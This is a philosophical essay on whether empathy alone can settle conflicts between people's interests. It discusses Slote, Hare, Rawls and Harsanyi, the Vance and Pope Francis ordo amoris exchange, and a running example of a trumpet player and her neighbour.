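In *Smith contra Slote*, Frazer objects to Slote much as Rawls objected to benevolence. He argues that deep concern for two people whose interests conflict "cannot determine what I should do". He thinks people need a theory of justice for such conflicts, and he prefers Smith's, in which the judge asks whether the injured person's resentment is appropriate.

Slote says that the public's desire to see criminals punished is not wrong, because people can have it without lacking empathy. But as Frazer points out, most people believe that punishing criminals is required, and Slote has shown only that it is permissible. If a lack of empathy is the only fault, a judge does nothing wrong by jailing Kant's convict out of concern for the victim, or by releasing him out of concern for the convict himself.

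### Slote's replies

In *A symposium on Michael Slote's The Ethics of Care and Empathy*, Slote, Noddings and colleagues (2010) debated several cases in which empathy for one party conflicts with empathy for another. The Hume scholar Annette Baier complained that Slote paid surprisingly little attention to "contradictory sympathies". A person can feel for both a poor woman who does not want to bear a child she can't look after and the fetus. Slote answered that he had discussed such balancing, and referred Baier to his treatment of Skokie, an Illinois town where neo-Nazis wanted to march and many Holocaust survivors lived.

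Slote argues that someone with full empathy will feel for the committed Nazi who cannot go on a march that matters deeply to him. But they will also feel for the survivors, whose pain if the march went ahead would be greater than his, and so they will want to stop it. John Cottingham, another contributor to the symposium, objected that this person learns through empathy only what each side would suffer, and decides by comparing the two amounts, as a utilitarian would.

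Slote said he was baffled by the objection that he is really a utilitarian. He replied that rival theories often agree about a case, and that his complaint against the liberals who would allow the march was that they had not empathised with the survivors. This answers the charge fairly, but it doesn't explain how to decide between two sides after empathising with both. In his later summary for Roughley and Schramme, Slote says that the authorities may restrain a wife-beater or a hate speaker if they empathise with everyone involved and recognise that some people "have more at stake than others". Empathy alone can be enough for morality only if that recognition is part of the empathy and not a further judgement about it.

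Cottingham made a similar complaint about Slote's treatment of a case in which miners are trapped underground. The mining company can pay for a rescue or spend the money on safety equipment that will save more lives in later years. Slote first said that choosing the equipment shows a lack of compassion. He then added that if it would save enormously more people, we might feel enough empathy for them to justify buying it. Cottingham thought Slote was now relying on arithmetic instead of feeling. Slote replied that many people who think it wrong to kill one person to save five also think it could be right to kill one to save a far larger number, and that nobody calls these people utilitarians.

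The comparison is good, but it doesn't show that feeling sets the threshold. People tend to empathise more with one identifiable victim than with many, so most people would probably still empathise more with the miners however large the other group became. Slote needs to appeal to a person whose empathy responds to numbers as it should, and he has to explain what makes that response the right one.

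Slote calls such a person's feeling "fully developed" empathy. In Roughley and Schramme's collection, Matthias Gottschalk considered five things this might mean: the empathy that is statistically normal, the most that people could achieve in a given culture, the most that a fully developed human being could achieve, the correct amount, or any amount above some minimum. He rejected all five. Two of them matter most for Ann and Ben, and both fail. If the standard is normal empathy, obligations will change whenever a society becomes harsher or kinder, and if it is the correct amount, somebody must know what is correct before they consult their feelings. Slote conceded that the phrase may have been misleading. He added that the difficulty of telling who has full empathy counts in his favour, because it explains why moral questions are often hard. It would explain that, but the same could be said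 of almost any theory with an unclear standard.

In the symposium, Julia Driver raised the case of a doctor doing triage, who has to dampen their empathy to avoid being overwhelmed by despair. She concluded that people need to step back from their feelings and correct them. Slote replied that the remedy for misguided empathy is more empathy. He argued that parents and schools can teach children to feel for distant people as well as for those around them, and that a nurse who really cares about her patients will learn to ration her concern so that exhaustion doesn't stop her from caring. Neither remedy helps a rested doctor with only one bed choose between two patients when the doctor already cares about both.

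Baier's most damaging criticism concerned property. She said that hurting people differs from wronging them, since a man who doesn't return a woman's love may hurt her badly without wronging her. To know which hurts are wrongs, people need to know who has a right to what, and she challenged Slote to show that anyone can tell "by empathy, what belongs to whom". She pointed out that the young women in the psychologist Carol Gilligan's studies were willing to steal medicine their children needed. Their empathy did not deter them and may well have been their reason.

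Slote thought that he could work out such details later, and gave some examples of harm in relationships. He held that sexually abusing a child is always wrong, but that wounding a lover who threatens you may not be. Few people of any school would disagree. Ann and Ben's case is harder, because it's unclear whether disappointing either neighbour would wrong them.

### Should the stronger feeling decide?

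Even when an adviser plainly feels more for one person, that feeling may not justify favoring them. Cottingham distinguishes explaining a response from justifying it. Slote had written that people are more horrified by soldiers who gun down villagers at close range than by airmen who kill villagers they never see. Cottingham agreed that people react this way but denied that this made the bombing less grave. Slote replied that he no longer knew what to think about that case. In *On Moral Sentimentalism*, Jörg Löschke raised the related worry that if duties weaken with distance, people would seem to have a weaker duty not to harm outsiders than not to harm their friends. Many people accept that they may do more for a friend, but far fewer think that they may injure a stranger for weaker reasons.

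Paul Bloom argues against deciding between people by how strongly we share their feelings. In *Against Empathy* (2016) he compares shared feeling to a spotlight that lights only what people point it at, and they tend to point it at those who are attractive, nearby or like themselves. He also doubts that anyone can share the feelings of more than one or two people at a time, so he thinks shared feeling can't guide policies that affect thousands. He instead recommends "rational compassion", which combines empathic concern with reasoning about benefits and drawbacks.

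This proposal counts against the sufficiency claim, because in rational compassion people use reasoning to choose. Someone who felt Bloom's cooler kind of compassion for both Ann and Ben would still need a way to compare the harms and benefits to each.

Persson and Savulescu accept most of what Bloom says about empathy's bias and its trouble with large numbers, but they still defend it. They argue that reason can direct empathy, because they take empathising to be imagining a feeling, and people can often choose what to imagine. Someone who notices that she has thought only about the trapped miners can deliberately imagine a miner whom the equipment would save ten years from now, and the resulting concern may move her to act. They call this reflective empathy and claim that it also supports a sense of justice.

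Empathy is still important on this view, but its strength no longer determines what we owe people. Slote takes the stronger empathy people feel for a drowning child they can see as evidence about what they owe that child. Persson and Savulescu regard it as a bias to correct. Both sides accept that people feel more for the nearby child, so more facts about empathy will not settle their disagreement about whether nearness matters morally.

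American politicians and commentators have had a cruder version of this argument. In *Toxic Empathy* (2024), the conservative Christian podcaster Allie Beth Stuckey accused progressives of using stories about sympathetic individuals to win support for harmful policies on abortion, immigration and other matters. In February 2025 Elon Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the West suffered from "suicidal empathy", a phrase he took from the marketing professor Gad Saad. He added that he did believe in caring about other people, but that one should have empathy for civilisation as a whole.

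Critics who call empathy toxic make much the same psychological point as Bloom, that a vivid individual can make people forget everyone else. Their opponents can equally say that fury over one citizen murdered by an immigrant blinds people to the thousands of harmless families the government deports. Since both sides can name people the other has overlooked, a critic who calls the empathy toxic, and not just incomplete, also has to hold that the overlooked people have the stronger claim. Musk's remark about civilisation is a view of that kind, and he didn't reach it by empathising with a civilisation, which has no feelings to share.

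### Vance, Pope Francis and the order of love

Vice President J. D. Vance stated such a ranking in a Fox News interview, which Armas (2025) dates to 29 January 2025. "[Y]our compassion belongs first to your fellow citizens," he told Sean Hannity, according to Catholic News Agency's *What is the 'ordo amoris'?* (2025). He called it a very Christian idea that people love their family first, then their neighbour, their community and their fellow citizens, and only then the rest of the world. He accused the far left of inverting this order. The Federalist's *J.D. Vance Is Right* (2025) welcomed the interview as a moral case for putting America first.

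Rory Stewart, a British former politician, called Vance's account more "pagan tribal" than Christian. Vance told him to look up *ordo amoris*, Latin for "the order of love", and said that denying a "hierarchy of obligations" went against common sense. He asked whether Stewart really thought he owed a stranger thousands of miles away as much as his own children.

The phrase comes from Augustine, who used it to define virtue. In a passage that Catholic News Agency quotes, he says that a just person loves nothing more or less than they ought to, and does not love equally what they ought to love unequally. Augustine's order is therefore a standard that people's love should meet. A father who felt more for his horse than for his son would have to change his feelings, and could not cite them as evidence that the horse came first.

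Pope Francis replied, without naming Vance, in a letter to the American bishops about mass deportations. The letter is dated 10 February 2025, and the Vatican published it the next day, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Francis takes aim at Vance's definition of 'ordo amoris'* (2025). In *Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops* (2025), Francis denies that Christian love is "a concentric expansion of interests" spreading gradually from oneself to other people and groups. He writes that people discover the true *ordo amoris* by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan and on a love that builds "a fraternity open to all, without exception".

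Francis insists that every human being has the same infinite dignity. A government can't tell from that alone which claims to meet first, but elsewhere in the letter he gives some indications. He says that society promotes the common good when it protects and integrates "the most fragile, unprotected and vulnerable", and that a nation has the right to keep its communities safe from people who have committed violent or serious crimes. So Francis gives special weight to need and allows public safety to limit what a migrant can claim, while Vance gives priority to closeness. Neither man says that officials should favor the people they feel for most.

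The parable cannot settle their dispute. A traveller lies beaten by the road, two respectable men pass by, and a Samaritan, a foreigner, stops to help. The story is a powerful argument against limiting compassion to one's own people. But only one man is wounded, so the Samaritan doesn't have to choose between helping a stranger and helping his own brother.

Catholics who joined the debate gave other kinds of reasons. The philosopher Edward Feser agreed with Vance, arguing that humans are social animals whose obligations begin in the family and extend outwards. The Jesuit James Martin answered that Jesus often criticised people who put family first, and that at the Last Judgement he will ask whether they welcomed the stranger. The quarrel continued after Francis died in April 2025, and Vance was still defending his relationship with him when he published a memoir, *Communion*, in June 2026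 (National Catholic Reporter, 2026).

Thomas Aquinas, whom both camps claimed, held that people should generally give more to those more closely connected with them. But in a passage that Catholic News Agency quotes, he said that in some cases one ought to help a stranger "in extreme necessity" before one's own father, if the father's need is less urgent. Pius Pietrzyk, a Dominican canon lawyer, told the agency that the order of charity is well established and that Catholics can legitimately disagree about how to apply it. Aquinas gave no figure for how much more urgent the stranger's need must be. A son who loves his father and pities the stranger has to judge that for himself, and he could feel strongly for both men and still not know whom to help first.

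## Should the stronger desire win once we feel both?

A son torn between his father and a stranger has two wishes and can satisfy only one. People often face such conflicts among their own wishes, and they usually ask which thing they want more. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and *Moral Thinking* (1981), the British philosopher R. M. Hare argued that someone who fully imagines two other people's positions can decide between them in the same way. If he is right, premise 3 of the argument against empathy is false, because the adviser's feelings for Ann and Ben do determine which want should prevail, namely the stronger one.

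### How Ben's preference becomes Ann's

In 1963, Hare used the example of a trumpet player whose neighbour dislikes the sound. According to Herold (2014), in *Perspective Taking and Moral Evaluation*, Hare adapted it from Braithwaite's two musicians, so his argument fits Ann and Ben closely. Suppose Ann prefers a full evening of playing to none by 6 units, and Ben prefers none by 3. Hare more or less assumes that people can compare the strengths of different people's preferences on one scale. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, accepts this assumption for the sake of argument but calls it highly contentious.

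Ann begins by imagining that she is in Ben's position, with his tastes, mood and wish for quiet in place of her own love of the trumpet. Hare claims that if she does this fully, she will acquire a preference of her own, as strong as Ben's is now, that there be no trumpet if she is ever in exactly his position. Hare defends this with the example of a man whose neck is being broken. Suppose an onlooker says he knows just how this feels but wouldn't mind if somebody did it to him. Hare thinks we could expose him by replying, "All right, if you don't mind, let's try". The philosopher Allan Gibbard named the underlying principle conditional reflection. Under this principle, anyone who fully knows what they would prefer in some situation must now have an equally strong preference about that situation.

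Ann could accept all this and still play, because she is not in fact Ben. But Hare thinks she cannot yet say she *ought* to play. In his view, a moral judgement expresses what the speaker wants all things considered, and it must apply to every case of the same kind, whoever occupies each position. Philosophers call this second requirement universalizability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Richard Mervyn Hare* illustrates the requirement with a case from *Freedom and Reason*. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B can simply decide to have A locked up. But if B says he ought to, he accepts a principle by which C ought to lock B up too, which he is unlikely to want. Hare thought the argument would work even if B had no debts, because the principle would still cover the imaginary case in which B was in A's position.

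Ann therefore needs one prescription that she can accept for both positions. She favours playing with a strength of 6 in her own position and opposes it with a strength of 3 in Ben's, so on balance she favours playing by 3. If the numbers were reversed, she would oppose playing by 3 and ought to put the trumpet away. The adviser can reach the same conclusions by imagining each neighbour's position in turn.

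Hare compares a conflict between two people's desires to an ordinary decision about one's own convenience. A motorist wants to park where a bicycle is standing. If the bicycle is his own, and moving it is less trouble than parking elsewhere, he moves it without any moral difficulty. If it belongs to someone else who mildly objects, Hare sees no reason to decide differently, because a motorist who fully imagines the cyclist's position will have both preferences himself, so the conflict becomes one between his own preferences.

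### What Hare adds to empathy

Hare thought his conclusion followed from the meanings of moral words once people knew the facts about one another's preferences, so he didn't claim that empathy alone was enough. Without universalizability, Ann could know exactly how Ben felt and still play without being inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare accepted that anyone can escape the argument by making no moral judgements.

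The argument also requires Ann to give equal weight to both positions. The principle "music comes before quiet" seems universal enough, since it names nobody and applies to everyone. When Ben's preference is stronger, Ann has to reject the principle only if her preference about being in his position counts as much as her preference about being in her own. Hare (1976), in *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism*, says this follows from prescribing for every position when any of them might be one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he can prove it from the logic of "ought" and "I". Someone could accept that they must give Ben's position some weight and still ask why that weight must be equal.

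Even with equal weights, Ann has to decide that the stronger preference should win. Hare takes this rule from prudence, but people do not always settle their own conflicts in favor of the stronger desire. Frankfurt's unwilling addict may crave the drug far more than he wants to abstain, yet want the desire to abstain to win. Hare's answer is to count only the desires people would have if they were fully informed and clear-headed, and the addict's craving might then shrink or disappear. But the adviser would have to weigh what Ann and Ben would want after this correction, and feeling what they actually feel this evening would not reveal that.

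We also need a way to measure how strong each desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one person who feels like doing something but, for no compelling reason, doesn't do it, and another who does it without noticing any prior wish. It suggests there may be no answer to which of them has the stronger preference. Ann might talk about her trumpet all day and then forget to practise, while Ben says little and quietly moves his bed to the other side of the flat. Advisers may rank their desires differently depending on whether they go by the feelings Ann and Ben express or by what they do.

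### Can you know a preference without having it?

Bernard Williams argued that people can know exactly what they would want in a situation without wanting it as strongly now. He knew that if his house caught fire, he would want above almost everything else to get his family out. That knowledge gave him a reason to take precautions, but he didn't feel the same desperate desire all day, and he thought it would be irrational to do so. Richard Brandt made a similar point about thirst. A man who has drunk nothing for four hours on a hot day wants water because his cells are dehydrated, and imagining dehydration, however vividly, does not have the same effect on the body.

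Hare replied that these examples show only how hard it is to represent an absent experience fully. He meant that, by definition, a person who lacks the matching preference has not yet fully represented the other person's state. He was not predicting what happens when people use their imagination.

This reply saves the principle, but Herold points out that if full representation includes acquiring the preference, Hare needs a separate reason to think that good moral judgement requires full representation. An adviser might know everything about Ben's evening, care about him, and want quiet for him with a strength of 2 units instead of 3. Hare can say that this adviser has not fully represented Ben's position. But the adviser may think that Ben is making too much of the noise, and that isn't obviously a failure to understand him.

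A person can also want too little. Herold takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people living with severe and lasting inequality often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting much more. They may be well informed, and it may be rational for them not to pine for what they can't get, so Hare's correction for ignorance and confusion would not necessarily restore the missing desires. Suppose Ben grew up in a crowded house where nobody let him sleep, and now barely hopes for quiet. Hare's method would give him less weight for that reason. Herold, following Adam Smith, thinks an onlooker should imagine what it would be fitting for such a person to feel, and may resent their treatment more than they do.

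Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, defends a restricted version of Hare's argument that could avoid this result. When people fail to recognise their own worth, someone who imagines their position may have to give their interests more weight than they do. This seems right about Ben, but the adviser must then judge Ben's worth before deciding how much of his preference to adopt. Daskal holds that the restricted argument puts important limits on moral judgements but does not establish utilitarianism by itself.

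### The evening that never happens

G. F. Schueler in 1984 and Ingmar Persson in 1989 pointed out a further gap in the argument. (Persson and Savulescu later defended reflective empathy.) Ann's preference for playing is about this evening, while her new preference for quiet is about an imaginary evening on which she is in Ben's position. If she plays tonight, she satisfies the first preference without frustrating the second, because the imaginary evening will never happen. Unlike the motorist with his own bicycle, who has two desires about one parking space, Ann has desires about different situations, so she has nothing to balance.

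Universalizability supplies the missing step when only two people are involved. Ann needs one prescription for both positions, so she can try extending her preference for playing to the imaginary evening. That preference has a strength of 6, so it outweighs the opposing preference for quiet, which has a strength of 3. If the numbers were reversed, she would extend the preference for quiet instead.

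This doesn't work for three people. Suppose Ben's daughter is staying with him and wants quiet for herself with a strength of 4. A utilitarian would add 6 − 3 − 4, get −1, and tell Ann not to play. But if Ann extends her preference of 6 for playing to the other two positions, it outweighs the preference of 3 in Ben's position and the preference of 4 in his daughter's. The two preferences for quiet are never added together, so Ann gets to play.

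Persson suggested that Ann pretend not to know which of the three positions is hers, treat each as equally likely, and choose what would satisfy her best on average, as the economist John Harsanyi had proposed. Hare rejected this because he wanted no pretence in moral reasoning. Rabinowicz agrees that people would have no reason to accept a conclusion if they had only pretended to accept its premises.

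Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried another repair in 1996. Ann starts with preferences of +6, −3 and −4 about the three positions, and has to replace them with a single preference, *x*, that is the same for all three. Rabinowicz and Strömberg propose that she should change her original preferences as little as possible. If she measures the change by ordinary straight-line distance, she has to find the *x* that makes this sum smallest:

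(6 − *x*)² + (−3 − *x*)² + (−4 − *x*)²

The answer is always the average of the starting numbers, which here is −1/3. Ann ends up slightly against playing, as a utilitarian would want. With only Ann and Ben, the average of +6 and −3 is +1.5, so she plays.

But Ann could measure the change in other ways, and Rabinowicz uses similar figures to show that the choice of measure matters. The results for the three people here are as follows.

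| What Ann tries to minimise | Resulting preference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | −1/3 | Quiet |
| The sum of the three differences | −3 | Quiet |
| The largest single difference | +1 | Trumpet |

Without the daughter, minimising the sum of the differences doesn't settle Ann's preference. Every value of *x* from −3 to +6 is equally close to the preferences she started with, so she could end up on either side. Minimising straight-line distance always gives the utilitarian answer, which Rabinowicz finds puzzling and admits he can't explain. Calculating this distance involves squaring the differences, which gives extra weight to large departures from anyone's preference. That looks like a concern for fairness, whereas utilitarians care only about the total.

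All three methods use the same preferences and treat the three positions alike. So Ann could empathise perfectly with everyone, accept universalizability, and still not know whether to play until she chose how to measure the change.

Daniel Elstein suggested a repair closer to Hare's original argument. Ann treats each preference as a moral consideration that applies in every position. She then has one consideration for playing tonight, with a strength of 6, and two against it, with strengths of 3 and 4. These all concern the same evening, so she can add them up. Rabinowicz prefers this version, but he doesn't know what entitles Ann to turn each preference into a moral consideration. Someone who already believed that everyone's wants matter morally would find that step easy, but Hare was trying to give people a reason to believe it.

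The philosopher Zeno Vendler denied that there was a gap. In his view, when Ann imagines being Ben, she imagines the same evening from the other side of the wall, so her preferences do conflict. Rabinowicz answers that this view removes Hare's reason for thinking that Ann will take on Ben's preference. Hare relied on her concern for herself in any situation she might be in, and that concern doesn't apply if she is imagining someone else's actual experience.

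An adviser who acts from empathic concern can avoid this difficulty more simply. The adviser wants Ann to enjoy this evening and Ben to have some peace during it, and those wishes conflict. But the adviser's wishes may not be as strong as Ann's and Ben's own. Slote, for example, thinks that even fully developed concern is stronger for some people than for others. To get Hare's result from concern alone, the adviser must care about both neighbours equally and want things for them in proportion to how much they want them.

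### Fanatics and sadists

Some people would accept terrible treatment for themselves if they were in their victims' position. In 1963 Hare admitted that his argument didn't work against such a "fanatic". A creditor who firmly believes that debtors deserve harsh treatment might sincerely want to go to prison if he were a debtor himself. He can then universalize his judgement without inconsistency.

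Hare later tried to close this loophole by treating ideals as preferences. In his 1976 essay, he says that someone making a moral decision must set aside their own ideals when judging what to do, but may count those ideals among the preferences to be weighed, since they are also one of the people affected. The creditor's belief in harsh treatment then counts only according to its strength, alongside the wishes of every debtor, and will almost certainly be outweighed.

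Hare accepts that his theory would require people to satisfy a Nazi's desire to have no Jews around if that desire were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering that getting rid of them would cause, but he says no actual Nazi had a desire that strong. He gives a similar answer about a sadist who wants to torture someone. He says the victim will normally suffer more than the sadist enjoys, the sadist can often find substitute pleasures or even a cure, and letting sadists have their way would have enormous side effects.

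These are good reasons to expect the right verdict in real cases. But Hare adds preferences together, so a large enough crowd of moderately hostile people could in principle outweigh a victim even if no single fanatic could. He could again cite the victim's suffering and the wider effects of persecution. Most people, though, would condemn the torture without needing to know how many spectators enjoyed it.

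Hare explains this reaction by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. In everyday life people are rushed, badly informed and inclined to favour themselves, so they do best to follow fairly simple principles that they would feel terrible about breaking. They should weigh preferences in full only when those principles conflict, when a case is highly unusual, or when they are choosing which principles to teach. On this view, Ann and Ben's adviser should probably apply a rule such as "no brass instruments after ten" this evening instead of estimating anyone's preferences. Such a rule would usually work better, provided that people chose it by weighing preferences carefully beforehand.

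Hare thinks people are right to live by ordinary principles, which give no weight to a sadist's pleasure, but he also thinks that, strictly speaking, the pleasure does count. Herold objects that this doesn't resolve the difficulty. When people evaluate rape, they give the rapist's desire no weight, rather than weighing it and finding it too weak, and they think this is correct even on calm reflection. If so, an adviser needs to judge which preferences deserve consideration before adding any up, and can't learn this from Hare's method of fully imagining everyone's position.

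A milder version of the problem could easily arise for Ann and Ben. Suppose a man across town learns about the trumpet. He will never hear it, but he strongly disapproves of women playing brass instruments. Hare left unresolved whether to count such preferences, though he was inclined to think a full theory would include them all. Many people would tell the adviser to ignore the man, however well the adviser understood him.

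### A spectator who makes the rounds

Rawls describes a more direct way to get from sympathy to a sum, though he is reconstructing the thinking behind classical utilitarianism, not defending it. An impartial spectator sympathises equally with everyone and imagines himself in each person's place in turn. Each imagined pleasure increases his approval and each imagined pain reduces it, so once he has considered everyone, the strength of his approval matches the net sum. If Ann's pleasure comes to 6 and Ben's distress to 3, he will approve of the playing with a strength of 3.

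This spectator needs only the psychology that Rawls finds in Hume, not Hare's theory of moral language. In that psychology, approval is a special kind of pleasure, and sympathy reproduces other people's pleasures in the onlooker. Rawls points out that the idea of an impartial spectator doesn't lead to this sum by itself, because an informed and impartial person might approve of whatever fits Rawls's own principles of justice. The sum follows only if the spectator's approval consists of everyone's pleasures and pains added together.

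Rawls objects that this treats everyone's desires as if they all belonged to one person. If Ann skips tonight's practice so that she will be fresh for a concert tomorrow, she bears the loss and gets the benefit. But if the adviser lets her play, Ben bears the loss and Ann gets the benefit. The loss and the benefit cancel out in the spectator's mind, but neither Ann nor Ben experiences both. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "mistakes impersonality for impartiality".

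The objection also applies to Hare. His 1976 essay tells people to do what they would wish, all in all, if they were going to occupy every affected person's situation, one after another in random order. He took this idea from C. I. Lewis. Someone living through the evening twice, once as Ann and once as Ben, could sensibly accept the bad evening for the sake of the good one.

The stakes can be higher than one disturbed evening. Hare, in *A utilitarian approach*, considers a choice between sparing five patients moderate pain and sparing one patient severe pain. He says he should help the five if their interests add up to more. The other patient then suffers more than any of the five would have, and gets nothing from their relief.

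Hare denies that adding up people's interests ignores the difference between persons. Utilitarians "are not blind", he says, and know that the patients are different people. They are trying to do justice between the patients, and he sees no way to do that except by showing them all equal respect, which he thinks leads directly to adding up their interests. Hare (1985), in *Rights, Utility, and Universalization*, calls it mysterious that critics who insist on equal concern object when utilitarians give equal weight to equal interests.

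He is right that adding up people's interests doesn't require forgetting that they are separate. But a doctor who treated the severe pain first could also claim to respect all six patients equally, since she would have done the same for whichever of them was suffering most. Respecting patients equally means not counting anyone's pain for less because of who they are, but it doesn't obviously require letting five smaller pains outweigh a larger one.

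Other utilitarians have defended the comparison with a single life. J. J. C. Smart, whom Rawls quotes, observed that it is rational to choose a painful visit to the dentist to prevent a worse toothache. He asked why it isn't equally rational to choose a similar pain for Jones if that is the only way to spare Robinson a pain as bad as the toothache. If a larger pain is worse than a smaller one, it may seem arbitrary to care which person feels each. Smart was replying to people who think fairness should limit the pursuit of happiness.

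An obvious answer is that the person who goes to the dentist is also the person who avoids the toothache, while Jones gets nothing in return. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had already questioned how much this difference matters. He thought people could just as well ask why they should care about their own future feelings as why they should care about other people's. Someone who gives up a pleasure today to benefit thirty years later may feel little closer to that future self than to a neighbour. If the sacrifice is still reasonable, Sidgwick's question is hard to dismiss.

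But people have more say over their own sacrifices than over other people's. A man who would rather put up with toothache than see a dentist may be foolish, but he is usually entitled to refuse treatment. Smart's question leaves out whether Jones has agreed to anything. Ben could accept that Ann's desire to play is twice as strong as his desire for quiet, and still ask why her gain gives him a reason to put up with the noise.

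## Does knowing how everyone feels pick out one fair rule?

Ben's question would remain even if nobody disputed how strong the two desires were. Suppose the adviser now has perfect empathy, and so knows exactly how good each possible evening would be for each neighbour, measured on the same scale for both. Ann can play all evening, play a short session or not play at all. If the neighbours can't agree on one of these, the quarrel will ruin the evening and both will score 0.

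| Evening | Ann | Ben | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full evening | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Short session | 7 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| No playing | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

An adviser who wants the largest total will choose the full evening, which gives Ann 3 more points than the short session and Ben 2 fewer. An adviser who multiplies the scores will choose the short session, which triples Ben's score compared with the full evening and lowers Ann's by less than a third. This rule comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. Strictly, it multiplies what each person gains over failing to agree, which is why the zeros matter. An adviser who cares most about whoever ends up worse off will choose no playing, because neither neighbour then scores below 4.

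All three advisers already know everything about how Ann and Ben feel, so more empathy can't bring them to agree.

Someone who distrusts all three rules might toss a coin between the full evening, which is Ann's favourite, and no playing, which is Ben's. Ann would then average 7 (halfway between 10 and 4) and Ben 2.5 (halfway between 1 and 4). The short session gives Ann the same 7 and Ben 3, so if averages are the right way to value a gamble, it is better for Ben and no worse for Ann. But the coin gives each neighbour an equal chance of getting exactly what they want, and we can't tell from the scores whether that is worth half a point to Ben.

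### Can anyone compare Ann's score with Ben's?

Many economists would have refused to draw up the table. Lionel Robbins argued influentially in the 1930s against comparing different people's utility, the economists' word for a score of how much someone prefers or benefits from an outcome. Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern theory of collective choice, wrote that such comparison "has no meaning". Suzumura (1996) says in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Extended Sympathy Type* that Arrow was applying a principle of Leibniz's, which Arrow took to imply that only observed differences can explain anything. If Ben suffered twice as much from noise as another man but behaved exactly the same, nobody could observe the difference.

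An adviser who gives up on comparing the neighbours can still try to treat them alike by scoring each one's worst option as 0 and best option as 1. For the full evening, the short session and no playing, Ann's scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 0.67 and 1. The sums are 1, 1.17 and 1, so even an adviser who wants the largest total will choose the short session. On the original scale, Ann had 6 points at stake and Ben had 3. The new scale removes that difference, which was the reason for choosing the full evening. So an adviser who adds scores needs to know whether Ann really has more at stake.

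Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought that people could find this out by empathy. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he says that we imagine being in another person's position, with that person's tastes, education, background and psychological make-up, and ask how much satisfaction we would get. This relies on what he calls the similarity postulate, under which we may assume that another person reacts much as we would, once we have allowed for the known differences between us. Nobody can test this assumption directly, but Harsanyi argues that people already rely on it when they take others to be conscious at all. He thinks it illogical to grant that other people enjoy a good dinner and then refuse to estimate how much.

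This is a good answer to someone who says that comparisons are meaningless, though it doesn't make them accurate. Harsanyi accepted that people often get them badly wrong, but said they have to make them anyway. A family with one nut left at the end of a trip can't let everyone go hungry because of philosophical scruples. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), Harsanyi admits that we may be unable to make some comparisons. If a group of people claim to love a very esoteric kind of abstract art that doesn't appeal to him, he may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves. Ben may be in much the same position when he hears a trumpet through the wall.

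Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends such comparisons, using the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. Counting these increases would measure everyone's happiness in a common unit. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that a more sensitive person would then gain more from the same improvement. If Ann noticed finer gradations of pleasure than Ben, her evening would score higher for that reason alone.

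### An equal chance of being either neighbour

Harsanyi believed that empathy, together with a theory of rational choice, could also lead to a rule. He published the idea in 1953, extended it in 1955 and returned to it in 1977. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because it made him rich is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, Harsanyi says, he should ask which system he would prefer if he had an equal chance of being in any position in it. He must do his best to disregard his wealth, though he doesn't have to forget it.

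Gandjour (2024) points out in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* that the observer completely takes over the other person's preferences, as in Hare's method. In the neighbours' case, the observer has an even chance of being Ann, who loves the trumpet, or Ben, who doesn't.

Harsanyi then applies expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. A person who follows it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. If there are *n* people, the observer has a 1/*n* chance of being each of them, so the value of an option is:

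(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ) / *n*

This is the average utility. If the scores in the table are utilities in the theory's sense, the averages are 5.5 for the full evening, 5 for the short session and 4 for no playing, so the observer chooses the full evening. When the number of people is fixed, the option with the largest average also has the largest sum.

Unlike a plain appeal to sympathy, the argument gives people a reason to add up everyone's welfare. Harsanyi regarded it as a modern version of Adam Smith's impartial observer, in which the equal chance of being anyone ensures impartiality and empathy provides the sympathy.

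The argument gets more complicated when someone's tastes are cruel. An observer who might turn out to be a sadist, with the sadist's tastes, has some reason to want the sadist to have victims. Hare counted such preferences but expected other people's suffering to outweigh them. Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, arguing that no amount of goodwill towards one man can oblige us to help him hurt another out of ill will. Most people will find Harsanyi's answer more appealing, but nobody learns it by imagining the sadist's life from the inside. Harsanyi thought moral philosophers still needed a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

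He also gave an argument that doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. It assumes that personal and moral preferences both follow expected utility theory, and that if some people prefer one option and nobody prefers the other, the preferred option is morally better. If individuals are also treated equally, it follows that the morally better option is the one with the larger sum of individual utilities.

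They look almost too weak to disagree with, but they have a surprising implication for gambles. Suppose a coin toss gives both neighbours, Ann and Ben, a treat on heads and neither of them a treat on tails. A second gamble gives a treat only to Ann on heads and only to Ben on tails. Each neighbour has an even chance of a treat in both gambles. If neither has a preference between the gambles, a version of Harsanyi's assumption that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use implies that the gambles are equally good. An adviser who dislikes inequality may prefer the first gamble, because it never gives a treat to only one neighbour. Such an adviser can reject the assumption while feeling just as warmly towards both neighbours.

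### Does an equal chance lead to the average?

In expected utility theory, a person's utilities are numbers that represent their choices between gambles. If Ann has no preference between a short session and an even chance of a full evening or no playing, her utility for the short session is halfway between her utilities for the other two. But the scores in the table were supposed to measure how good each evening would be for her. Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* disputed Harsanyi's argument against giving weight to inequality, and economists have since debated whether Harsanyi ever connected these two kinds of number.

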